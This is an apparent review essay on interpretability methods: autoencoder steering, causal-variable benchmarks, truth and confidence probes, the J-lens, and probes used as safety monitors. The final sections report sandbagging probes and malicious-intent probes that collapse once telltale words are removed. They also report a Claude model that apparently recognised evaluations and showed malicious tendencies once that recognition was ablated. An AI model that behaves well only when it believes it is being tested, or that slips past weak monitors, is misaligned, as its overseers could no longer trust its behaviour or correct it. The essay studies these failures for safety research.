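The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well single features track single concepts. For each concept value zⱼ, the researchers found the feature fⱼ* that correlated with it most strongly on the training sentences. They then computed

MCC = (1/n) Σⱼ ρ(fⱼ*, zⱼ)

where ρ is the correlation on test sentences in which the concepts are unrelated to one another. (For a concept with several values, they averaged over the values first.)

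They also made the training data misleading by adding positive sentences about science, which raised the correlation between "positive" and "science" to as much as 1. Probes had a higher MCC than any autoencoder up to a correlation of 0.9, but their MCC began to decline at about 0.5. This decline is expected, because a probe for "science" can use signs of positive sentiment if the two nearly always occur together. Sparse shift autoencoders kept roughly the same MCC even at a correlation of 1. Sparse shift and top-K autoencoders did best among the methods without labels.

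Even the best autoencoders had an MCC well below 1. To find out why, the researchers trained classifiers to predict each concept from all the features together and recorded how important each feature was. Let Pᵢⱼ be concept j's share of the total importance of feature i, and let Qᵢⱼ be feature i's share of the total importance for concept j. Then

disentanglement of feature i = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ

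DCI completeness of concept j = 1 + Σᵢ Qᵢⱼ log Qᵢⱼ

The base of the logarithm is the number of concepts for disentanglement and the number of features for DCI completeness, so both scores run from 0 to 1. Disentanglement is 1 if a feature helps to predict only one concept. DCI completeness is 1 if a concept needs only one feature, which has nothing to do with whether nullifying that feature would damage behaviour. (DCI is the name of the framework that defines these scores.)

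Suppose there are four features and two concepts. Features 1 and 2 are equally useful for predicting tense, and features 3 and 4 are equally useful for predicting voice. Each feature has a disentanglement of 1 because it helps predict only one concept, but each concept has a DCI completeness of 0.5 because two of the four features are equally useful for predicting it.

The real autoencoders showed the same pattern of high disentanglement and low DCI completeness. A probe usually needed about ten features to come close to its best performance. The autoencoders also scored high on whether any classifier could recover the concepts and whether a simple one was enough. From these results, the researchers expected that steering a feature might fail to change its concept, because the concept was spread over several features, but they did not expect it to change many other concepts.

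### Steering the same features

To test this prediction, the researchers took the feature that correlated most with each concept value and set it to five times its largest value on the training data. They let the rest of the model run and used a linear probe on the last layer to measure how the log odds of every concept value changed. Let Δ(j | i) be the change in value j after steering the feature for value i. The two scores are

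steering selectivity of feature i = |Δ(i | i)| / Σⱼ |Δ(j | i)|

independence of value i = |Δ(i | i)| / Σⱼ |Δ(i | j)|

where j covers only values of other concepts. A steering selectivity of 1 means that the feature changed its target as much as it changed all of those other values combined. Scores can exceed 1.

The table gives the average steering selectivity for each type of autoencoder, with the best feature's score in brackets.

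| Autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering usually raised the target concept, but it also changed concepts that had seemed unrelated to the feature. For a sentiment feature, where there are eight values of other concepts, a score of 0.29 means that each of them changed by only about 43% as much as the target on average. At a score of 0.84, the figure is about 15%.

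Correlating the concepts in the training data had no consistent effect on steering selectivity, and a high MCC did not guarantee high steering selectivity. Sparse shift autoencoders were among the best at identifying concepts, but in Pythia, at a correlation of 0.1, they had the same average steering selectivity as the ReLU autoencoders. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers trained the sparse shift autoencoders on the last layer and the others on a middle layer.

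A direction can predict only one concept and still change another when it is used for steering. For example, let t and s be unrelated properties, each +1 or −1, and let the activation be (t + s, s). A probe with weights (1, −1) computes (t + s) − s = t, so it predicts t perfectly and its output carries no information about s. A probe with weights (0, 1) reads s. Steering by adding (1, −1) to the activation raises the reading of t by 2 but also lowers the reading of s by 1. To change t alone, we would have to add (1, 0), which differs from the direction that reads t. A sparse autoencoder learns separate directions for reading and writing, which may help, but its training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not test whether each feature can change one concept alone.

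In this example, the unwanted effect on s doesn't depend on any interaction between the two properties. The same seems to be true of the real features. When the researchers steered two features at once, the effect on a concept almost exactly equalled the sum of the separate effects, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. Two features can therefore each change several concepts without interfering with each other's effects. For sparse shift autoencoders, the effects probably add automatically, because the features are in the last layer, where a linear probe measures the result, and there is no later computation in which they could interact.

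The features that detect a concept in the input may differ from those that control it in the output, so the researchers may have steered the wrong ones. They therefore repeated the experiment with features chosen for their estimated effect on the last-layer probe. These features had much larger effects, but steering selectivity and independence were generally slightly lower.

The experiment's main weakness is that it measured the effects of steering with a probe. A change in the last layer's log odds need not change the text the model writes, and the researchers checked the text in only a few examples. Setting a feature to five times its usual maximum may also produce activations unlike any in the probe's training data. The experiment did not steer along the linear probes' directions, so it is unclear whether doing so would have had more selective effects. The results are still good evidence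 that correlations alone did not predict what steering would change.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released in 2025, tests methods on several tasks, each paired with a simple algorithm. In its track for locating causal variables, a method must find the part of an activation that plays the role of a given variable in the algorithm. The benchmark then swaps that part between inputs and measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that produce the output predicted from the algorithm.

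One task consists of multiple-choice questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" The proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right choice and then looks up its letter. In two-digit addition, the variable is whether adding the last digits produces a carry, as in 17 + 25 but not 13 + 25. A third task, RAVEL, concerns the country, continent and language of a city. The other tasks are the John-and-Mary sentences and grade-school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and the benchmark uses a model for a task only if the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly.

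*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists the original scores alongside later ones. The table shows IIA for Llama-3.1 8B, in percent. The main score is an average over layers and test sets, and the score in brackets is for the best layer. "Selected" means the method learned which neurons or features to swap.

| Part swapped | Continent of a city | Carry in addition | Position of the right choice | Letter of the answer |
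|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from distributed alignment search (DAS) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) | 77 (91) | 94 (100) |
| Selected neurons | 68 (80) | 47 (58) | 66 (73) | 86 (100) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 64 (72) | 38 (55) | 58 (65) | 80 (99) |
| Whole activation | 53 (62) | 35 (45) | 46 (68) | 77 (100) |

DAS had the highest average in every column except the carry in Gemma-2 2B, and autoencoder features did worse than plain neurons. This is disappointing for sparse autoencoders, since their purpose is to separate concepts that neurons mix together. The letter of the answer is too easy a target to distinguish the methods at the best layer, where even swapping the whole activation works every time. All the methods did poorly on the carry, especially in Gemma-2 2B, where DAS averaged 31%, selected neurons averaged 33%, and no method exceeded 44% at any layer.

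The benchmark shows which parts of an activation can control a variable. But none of these methods is a probe trained to decode the variable, so the results don't show whether probe accuracy would have predicted the ranking.

Later entries did better on some variables. One team extended DAS by passing the features through nonlinear functions during training. For Llama, the simpler version raised average IIA from 75% to 84% for continent, from 58% to 70% for country and from 63% to 72% for language, but did not improve on DAS for the carry. A more flexible version, which added a multi-layer perceptron, scored almost the same as the simpler one on the city variables.

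Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible method may find variables that the model does not have. The similar scores suggest that the added flexibility did not produce the gains on the city variables, but they do not rule out this problem. A comparison with a network that cannot do the task would be a better test.

Comparing a method with random directions is also useful. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes another method and tests it at every layer with the benchmark's own code. On the city task, the method's best accuracy at each layer closely followed that of a random subspace. Finding the right directions may therefore contribute little to an IIA that looks respectable without this comparison.

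The same tests showed why an average over layers can understate how well a method works. In the multiple-choice tasks, swaps in early layers worked best at the answer symbol, while swaps in late layers worked best at the last token. A method applied at only one position would appear to lose the variable partway through the model, even though the information had just moved to another position.

### Probes and alignment search in CausalGym

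*CausalGym* (2024), an earlier comparison that did include probes, tested seven methods on 29 grammatical tasks, such as choosing between "he" and "she" after a name. Each method picked a direction, and the benchmark measured how much swapping along that direction changed the odds of the two possible next words. The directions picked by DAS had the largest effect.

DAS has an advantage in such a comparison because, unlike a probe, it is trained on the model's output. With enough freedom, it might also learn to produce arbitrary outputs. Hewitt and Liang had used control tasks to test whether a probe could learn random labels. To check for the same problem in interventions, *CausalGym* adapted these tasks to measure how much of a method's effect on the output reflects its ability to learn any mapping it is given.

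The published ranking underrated probes because of a mistaken call in the benchmark's code, which Tanyel and Ayvaz found and corrected. On the 19 tasks they re-examined, the correction raised the effects of probes and of the difference between class averages to nearly the effect of swapping the whole activation. The effects of two methods that do not use labels, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, stayed low on most of these tasks. DAS remained first on every task at all five model sizes they reran.

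In the published results, DAS typically had two to three times the effect of swapping the whole activation. Its training objective tends to produce this excess, so ranking first is not obviously an advantage here. The corrected probes have nearly the same effect as swapping the whole activation.

Among these benchmarks, the most favourable result for probes comes from simple grammatical choices, where directions trained only to predict a property had about as much effect on the output as the whole activation. This suggests that probe directions often matter for behaviour in such tasks, but it doesn't show that high accuracy would identify the cases where they don't.

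### Systems whose mechanism is known

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether more than thirty metrics can distinguish correct explanations from false ones. It uses ten systems with accepted explanations, including a gas of simulated particles, a population of predators and prey, an old computer processor, and a small transformer that a compiler built to rank numbers. For each system, the researchers wrote a correct explanation and at least one false one.

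For the probe accuracy metric, the researchers trained a probe to predict an explanation's variables from the system's internal states, and counted high accuracy as evidence for the explanation. In six experiments with carefully chosen false explanations, neither probe accuracy nor any other metric based on information or representational similarity consistently distinguished true explanations from false ones.

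One of the experiments shows why. The real system computes m = 2x + 1 and, separately, y = 3x + 2. The false explanation makes m a cause of y, with y = 1.5m + 0.5. Since 1.5(2x + 1) + 0.5 = 3x + 2, the false explanation gives the correct y whenever the system runs normally, so a probe that can read m and y will support both explanations equally. But suppose x = 1, which makes m = 3 and y = 5. If a researcher then sets m to 9, the false explanation predicts that y will become 14, while in the real system y stays at 5.

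The compiled transformer illustrates a similar limitation. In one false explanation of it, the smallest number gets the highest rank. For three different numbers with ranks 0, 1 and 2, this reversed rank is always 2 minus the true rank, so if a linear probe can be trained to read one, it can also be trained to read the other.

Interventions did better, but not all intervention metrics detected every error. Méloux and colleagues propose the causal abstraction error (CAE), the average disagreement between an explanation and a system after matching interventions:

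CAE = E[D(what the explanation predicts, what the system does)]

D measures the difference between two results, and E is the average over randomly chosen interventions, some of which change parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. The table shows which errors each metric detected.

| Error in the false explanation | IIA | CAE without changing omitted parts | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| It omits a resource that affects the number of prey | No | No | Yes |
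| It omits a backup path that is normally inactive | No | No | Yes |
| It gives the wrong value for an intermediate step | No | Yes | Yes |
| It treats a side effect as a cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is wrong about states that normal inputs never produce | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It treats a cause as a side effect | No | Yes | Yes |

The backup path is similar to the redundant components in language models. The system's output is "m or (a xor b)", where "a xor b" is true only if a and b differ. Normally they are the same, so the output is m. An explanation that ignores a and b therefore looks correct until somebody changes one of them without the other, and swapping only m can never reveal the mistake.

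In the experiment with the wrong intermediate value, the system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the explanation has m = 3x and then z = ⅔m + 3. If we swap in m from an input with x = 5, the system gives 10 + 3 = 13 and the explanation gives ⅔ × 15 + 3 = 13. IIA compares only the outputs, so it does not detect that the explanation has the wrong value for m.

Whether this explanation is false depends on how we translate between it and the system. If we treat the explanation's m as the system's m multiplied by 1.5, like a length in different units, the two agree completely. The researchers could count the difference as an error because they fixed the translation in advance. In a neural network, where a researcher has to learn the translation, failing to notice a change of units may be harmless.

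Probes also did poorly partly because of how the test was designed. The six false explanations either match the true one in normal operation or differ from it only under particular interventions, so a metric that only observes the system cannot be expected to distinguish them from the true one. In the wider benchmark, which also included cruder errors, metrics based on causal abstraction still did best overall. The experiments show that probe accuracy can fail to expose a false explanation, but they do not measure how often researchers who rely on it will accept one.

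For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a false explanation almost every time. To see how this number grows, the researchers compiled transformers that rank longer lists and proposed an explanation that was wrong only when the first number was the smallest. In a list of ℓ different numbers, this happens with probability 1/ℓ, and they needed roughly 2.5ℓ interventions for a 95% chance of detecting the error. The number needed depended on how rare the error was and hardly at all on the size of the transformer.

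### How far the results generalise

If features in Pythia-70M can predict a single concept and still change several when steered, that is enough to show that prediction does not guarantee separate control, even though the experiment is small. But we can infer little about larger models from the average steering selectivity, because it comes from two models and four simple concepts and varies a good deal with the type of autoencoder. The researchers aimed to understand why steering might fail, which they distinguish from measuring how often it fails in practice.

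The synthetic sentences may be less of a problem than they seem, because Pythia and Gemma learned their representations from ordinary text, not from the grammar. Public autoencoders trained on ordinary text also had about the same MCC as the best ones trained on the synthetic sentences. But the synthetic sentences are short and uniform, and their concepts have a few clear values. Concepts such as honesty or confidence vary by degree and are hard to separate from the rest of a text, so I expect their features to overlap more.

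MIB uses larger models and more realistic questions, but its answers about how the models work are less certain, because a model may not use the algorithm MIB specifies even though that algorithm solves the task correctly. The low scores for the carry in Gemma could mean that the methods failed to find it, or that Gemma adds numbers without computing a carry. A low IIA doesn't show which is true, but a high IIA is informative if it holds up under the right controls.

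The mechanisms of the simulated systems are known for certain, but only one of the ten systems is a neural network, and a compiler gave it much tidier internal states than training would. A metric that fails on such a system is unlikely to be reliable on a language model. Passing is weaker evidence of reliability, because the researchers also supplied the correct translation between each system and its explanation, and somebody studying a language model would have to search for that translation.

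## Evidence from larger language models: truth, confidence and reportable concepts

Researchers studying capable models often make claims about properties that are harder to determine than tense or grammatical number, such as whether a model treats a statement as true, how confident it is in an answer, or which concept it is processing. Even without known values for these properties, researchers can test whether a direction that predicts one of them also changes the model's behaviour.

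### Truth probes with similar accuracy and different effects

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To get statements that would be easy for these models, they filled in templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" and "x is larger than y". They made other sets by negating these statements or joining two of them with "and" or "or".

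True statements tend to be plausible text, so a truth probe might only be detecting plausibility. For the city statements, the correlation between truth and the probability the 70B model gave the text was 0.85. For the negated ones it was −0.63, because the model gives France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also built a set of nonfactual texts that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. A probe trained on this set learns to detect plausibility from texts that contain no factual claims.

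To find where the models might represent truth, the researchers patched activations between a false statement ("The city of Chicago is in Canada") and a true one that replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto". Three groups of activations affected whether the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE": those at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. The later experiments used the group at the end of the statement.

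The researchers compared three ways of finding a direction there. One was ordinary logistic regression. Another, which they call mass-mean probing, takes the difference between the average activations for true and false statements:

θ = μ_true − μ_false

The last was contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels and looks for a direction that separates statements from their opposites.

They then added each direction to the activations for false Spanish translations, or subtracted it for true ones, and asked the model whether the statement was true. Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). For false statements,

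effect = (D after the edit − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

If D is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, an edit that raises it from −0.6 to 0.3 has an effect of 0.75. An effect of 1 means that the model labels the false statements true as confidently as it does the true ones.

| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
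|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Plausible and implausible text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
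| | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The three kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. Those trained on number comparisons all had more than 95% accuracy, yet in the 13B model the logistic regression direction moved false statements only 7% of the way to true. Adding "smaller than" statements to training data that had only "larger than" statements made probes more accurate on translations, but it lowered the mass-mean effect in the 13B model from 0.71 to 0.26. The probes differed much less in the 70B model.

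The earlier example with an activation of (t + s, s) shows how two directions can differ in this way. Logistic regression converges to weights of (1, −1), which read t perfectly, while the difference between the class averages is (2, 0). When t = −1 and s = 1, the activation is (0, 1). Adding (2, 0) gives (2, 1), the activation for t = 1 and s = 1. Adding (1, −1) gives (1, 0), which the probe classifies as t = 1 but which matches no input, because s has also changed to 0. The direction (2, 0) is the better edit even though it is the worse classifier, since the first coordinate alone is 0 for half of the inputs.

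Part of the gap may come from the size of the edits. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it would move its probe's output from the value for the average false statement to the value for the average true one. For a linear probe with weights w, this makes the edit equal to the part of θ that lies along w, so it can never be longer than θ, which is the mass-mean edit. If w is at 60 degrees to θ, the logistic regression edit is half as long as the mass-mean edit.

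The plausibility results are also a reason for caution about the causal evidence. The mass-mean direction from nonfactual text moved false translations 70% of the way to true in the 13B model, although probes trained on that text did worse than chance on some sets where true statements tend to be improbable. The intervention test used only affirmative translations, for which truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, so it could hardly distinguish a truth direction from a plausibility direction. Negated translations, for which the correlation is −0.89, would have been a better test. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

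### Statements that are neither true nor false

A truth probe also depends on what counts as the alternative to truth in its training data. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) object that most probes have only two labels. A model may have no information for or against "The city of Bissau is in Congo", but a two-label probe must still classify the statement as true or false. Its score is also hard to interpret, since 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe cannot classify the statement.

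Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a third class, "neither", for statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Their datasets cover cities, medicines and word definitions. They trained three probes, each to separate one class (true, false or neither) from the other two, and combined the results into a probability for each class. Most truth probes use only the last token of a statement, but these use every token and learn which ones are informative. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad chose this design because they assume that nothing before "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia" can be true or false.

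Across 16 open models, common probing methods did not find a truth direction that was both reliable and transferable to other data. In some settings they did worse than asking the model. The direction that picked out true statements was also not the opposite of the one that picked out false statements. For example, if true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (0, 1) and the rest at (0, 0), the direction for truth is (1, 0) and the direction for falsehood is (0, 1), not (-1, 0).

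If truth and falsehood are separate in this way, subtracting a truth direction need not make the model treat a statement as false. The interventions on Llama 2 partly fit this picture. In the 70B model, every direction from a truth dataset was better at making the model label true statements false (effects of 0.89 to 1.03) than at making it label false ones true (0.54 to 0.81). However, the same pattern would appear if any disturbance made the model more likely to answer "FALSE".

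Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models encode a third signal for statements that are neither true nor false. The evidence seems weaker to the extent that these statements use invented names, because a probe could succeed by detecting unfamiliar words. Statements about real but obscure places would be a harder test.

### Confidence and accuracy under the same interventions

The evidence from probes and interventions agrees much better for a model's confidence. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the parts of a model that produce an answer also produce its uncertainty about that answer. They had each model answer every question 32 times, recorded the share of correct answers, and trained a logistic probe to predict this share from the last layer's activation at the end of the question. If a model answers a question correctly 47% of the time, the probe should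 output 0.47.

They measured the probe's output while intervening elsewhere in the model. In one experiment, they replaced the input vectors for the subject of the question with zeros, then restored the activation at one location to its normal value. They checked whether m, the probability of the correct first token, and p, the probe's output, recovered by the same proportion.

If the same parts of the model matter for both,

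(m_restored − m_damaged) / (m_normal − m_damaged) ≈ (p_restored − p_damaged) / (p_normal − p_damaged)

Suppose the damage lowers m from 0.8 to 0.2 and p from 0.9 to 0.3. A restoration that brings p back to 0.6 undoes half the damage, so m should be about 0.5.

Teplica and colleagues also set the outputs of attention and MLP layers to zero, either one layer at a time or in random groups, since large models often tolerate the loss of a single layer. In eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters and five sets of mostly factual questions, accuracy and the probe mostly responded to the same interventions. In one exception, a question about who owns Google Street View, restoring the damaged word "Google" raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the correct answer, also "Google". The researchers excluded cases where the model was confidently wrong, because they could not identify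 components that contributed to a correct answer.

This is good evidence that answers and confidence have shared causes, but it does not show that the model uses the confidence signal. Suppose an early component u feeds both h1 and h2 in the toy network, whose output is sign(h2). Ablating u disrupts both the output and a probe on h1, even though the output doesn't depend on h1. To test completeness, a researcher would have to change the confidence direction itself and see whether the model hedged or declined to answer more often. Some of the agreement is also to be expected, because the probe reads the last layer at about the point where the model starts its answer. An intervention that leaves that activation unchanged cannot affect either measurement.

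### Concepts that a model is poised to say

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which finds directions by their effect on the output instead of by their ability to predict labels. The method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, it computes

J = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)]

The derivative measures how a small change to the activation h at position t would change the last layer's activation at the same or a later position t′. E is the average over positions and 1,000 texts. Multiplying h by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that the activation would make the model more likely to say, now or later, on average across contexts.

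Each token therefore has its own direction v at each layer, and researchers can use these directions to exchange one concept for another. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" never mentions a spider, but "spider" scores highly in the middle layers. If the activation contains c₁ times v_spider and c₂ times v_ant, exchanging the two amounts gives

h + (c₁ − c₂)(v_ant − v_spider)

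and leaves everything perpendicular to both directions unchanged. After this swap, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

The researchers repeated the test on 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the new concept's answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers did, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that later layers worked out the new answer from the new concept, and that the result wasn't simply due to v_ant already containing some of the answer "6".

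A more direct comparison with ordinary probes used concept vectors computed without the J-lens. Each vector was the average activation for one concept minus the average for other concepts, much like a mass-mean direction. The researchers split each vector into a combination of 16 or 25 J-lens directions and a remainder, then swapped along each part. In one experiment, the model named an item it had been asked to think of, such as a sport. In the other, it answered questions with an unstated step.

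| What they swapped | New item among the model's top 5 outputs | New answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept vector made of J-lens directions | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-lens part held at its normal value | 0% | 6% |

The J-lens part accounted for 6–7% of the vector's variance in the first experiment and roughly 10–15% in the second, but it produced most of the effect. Most of what distinguishes a concept in the activations therefore contributed little to these answers, and much of what it did contribute depended on later layers copying the concept back into J-lens directions. The result for naming an item partly follows from the method, because the J-lens selects directions that make the model say particular words. The result for unstated steps is more informative, because the model never says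 the swapped concept.

Another experiment shows that one representation can be complete for some behaviours and not for others. Researchers swapped the model's "Spanish" and "French" directions while it processed a Spanish passage. The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all of these tasks, even though the swap changed only some of the answers.

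The model can also use information that does not appear in the J-lens. When it continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked it for the number of characters in a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping them changed its answer but not its line breaks.

Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position reduced accuracy on the questions with unstated steps to near zero when the ablation covered the widest range of layers. The same ablation barely affected accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions or sentiment classification. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, perhaps because it then had less to keep track of internally.

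The J-lens is an approximation that relies on small changes and averages, and it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Swaps of number words often failed, perhaps because the model handles small numbers in some other way or because the lens has the wrong directions for them. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the readouts mix important concepts with predictions of tokens about to appear, so a word in the readout is not necessarily an intermediate step in the model's reasoning.

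### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

The same contrast between prediction and effect applies to single neurons. Researchers usually describe a neuron by the texts that activate it, but an MLP neuron affects the rest of the model by adding a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, interprets neurons by the vectors they add, partly with the J-lens.

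One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also for the evangelist John, and in both cases it adds "John". An automated description of the texts that activate it does not mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated inputs may therefore have a fairly simple effect.

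A neuron can have a clear effect without being necessary. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although these neurons generally represented related concepts. A group of neurons may be complete for a fact even if no single neuron in it is, as with h1 and h2 in the network with output sign(h1 + h2).

A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, finds that neurons are usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, but steer models about as well as trained methods do. It also finds that most of the "unlearning" methods it tested, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, appear to hide the knowledge instead, impairing the model's behaviour without removing the underlying representation.

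### Monitoring a model and explaining it

How much this matters depends on what a probe is for. A monitor has to flag a property, such as a malicious request, on inputs it has not seen before. For monitoring, a probe on h1 in the toy network is as good as a probe on h2, even though h1 does not affect the output. Researchers at Anthropic found that linear probes detected attempts to bypass a model's safeguards about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no extra computation. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such probes are becoming more important because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less text to monitor.

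Researchers make a stronger claim when they use a representation to explain a model's behaviour. If they say that a model refused a request because it represented the request as harmful, they need evidence that changing the representation would have changed the refusal. Anyone who wants to edit the behaviour needs the same evidence.

The obvious objection to this division is that a monitor may fail if it detects something that merely accompanies the property, and there is good evidence that this happens. *The Illusion of Intent* tested probes for malicious intent that had near-perfect scores across several datasets. Removing the most predictive words lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10, which means the probes then usually ranked harmless prompts above malicious ones. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* studied probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance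 by a model). Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as instructions or written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points.

Neither result rules out that the models used the information the probes detected. A suspicious word might affect both a model's answer and a probe's score. Causal evidence might not have exposed the problem. Intervening on the plausibility direction in Llama 2 substantially changed the model's true-or-false answers, but the direction would have been a very poor lie detector for negated statements. The more direct safeguard is to test a monitor on inputs where the property and the features that usually accompany it do not occur together.

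The case for causal evidence is stronger when developers keep training a model after fitting the probe. Training tends to preserve a representation that the model relies on, because errors in it would worsen performance, whereas an unused copy can drift without that effect. This protection is far from complete, since even representations that a model uses can change their role. The independent post *a necessity check for linear safety probes* quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview as finding that the causal effects of individual features often changed during later training.

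That post also tested whether directions for refusal and sycophancy could detect a behaviour, steer it and remove it. In one version of Gemma 2, the difference between class averages detected refusal well, and subtracting it reduced refusals, but projecting it out raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. Correcting the direction for the largest source of variation within each class, then projecting it out, lowered the rate by 17 points. Projecting out the first direction probably failed because some other property, such as formality, also differed between the two classes. In the (t + s, s) example, if s agrees with t three quarters of the time, the difference between the averages becomes (3, 1) instead of (2, 0), so it no longer isolates t.

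No method of finding the direction was always best. For sycophancy in Llama 3, projecting out the difference of averages worked, but projecting out the logistic regression direction did not. The post treats removal as the only proof that a model uses a direction. This is too strict, because redundancy and self-repair can preserve a behaviour even after a direction the model uses is removed. Its practical advice to people who plan to edit a model is still sound, since a high detection score and successful steering do not show that removing the direction will stop the behaviour.

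The same reading can sometimes help both to detect a representation and to find out whether it affects behaviour. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that, in safety tests, the J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when a Claude model apparently recognised that a scenario was an evaluation. The words only need to appear reliably to flag such cases. To find out whether the model was behaving well because it recognised the test, the researchers ablated these representations, and in some cases the model then showed malicious tendencies that it had not shown before.
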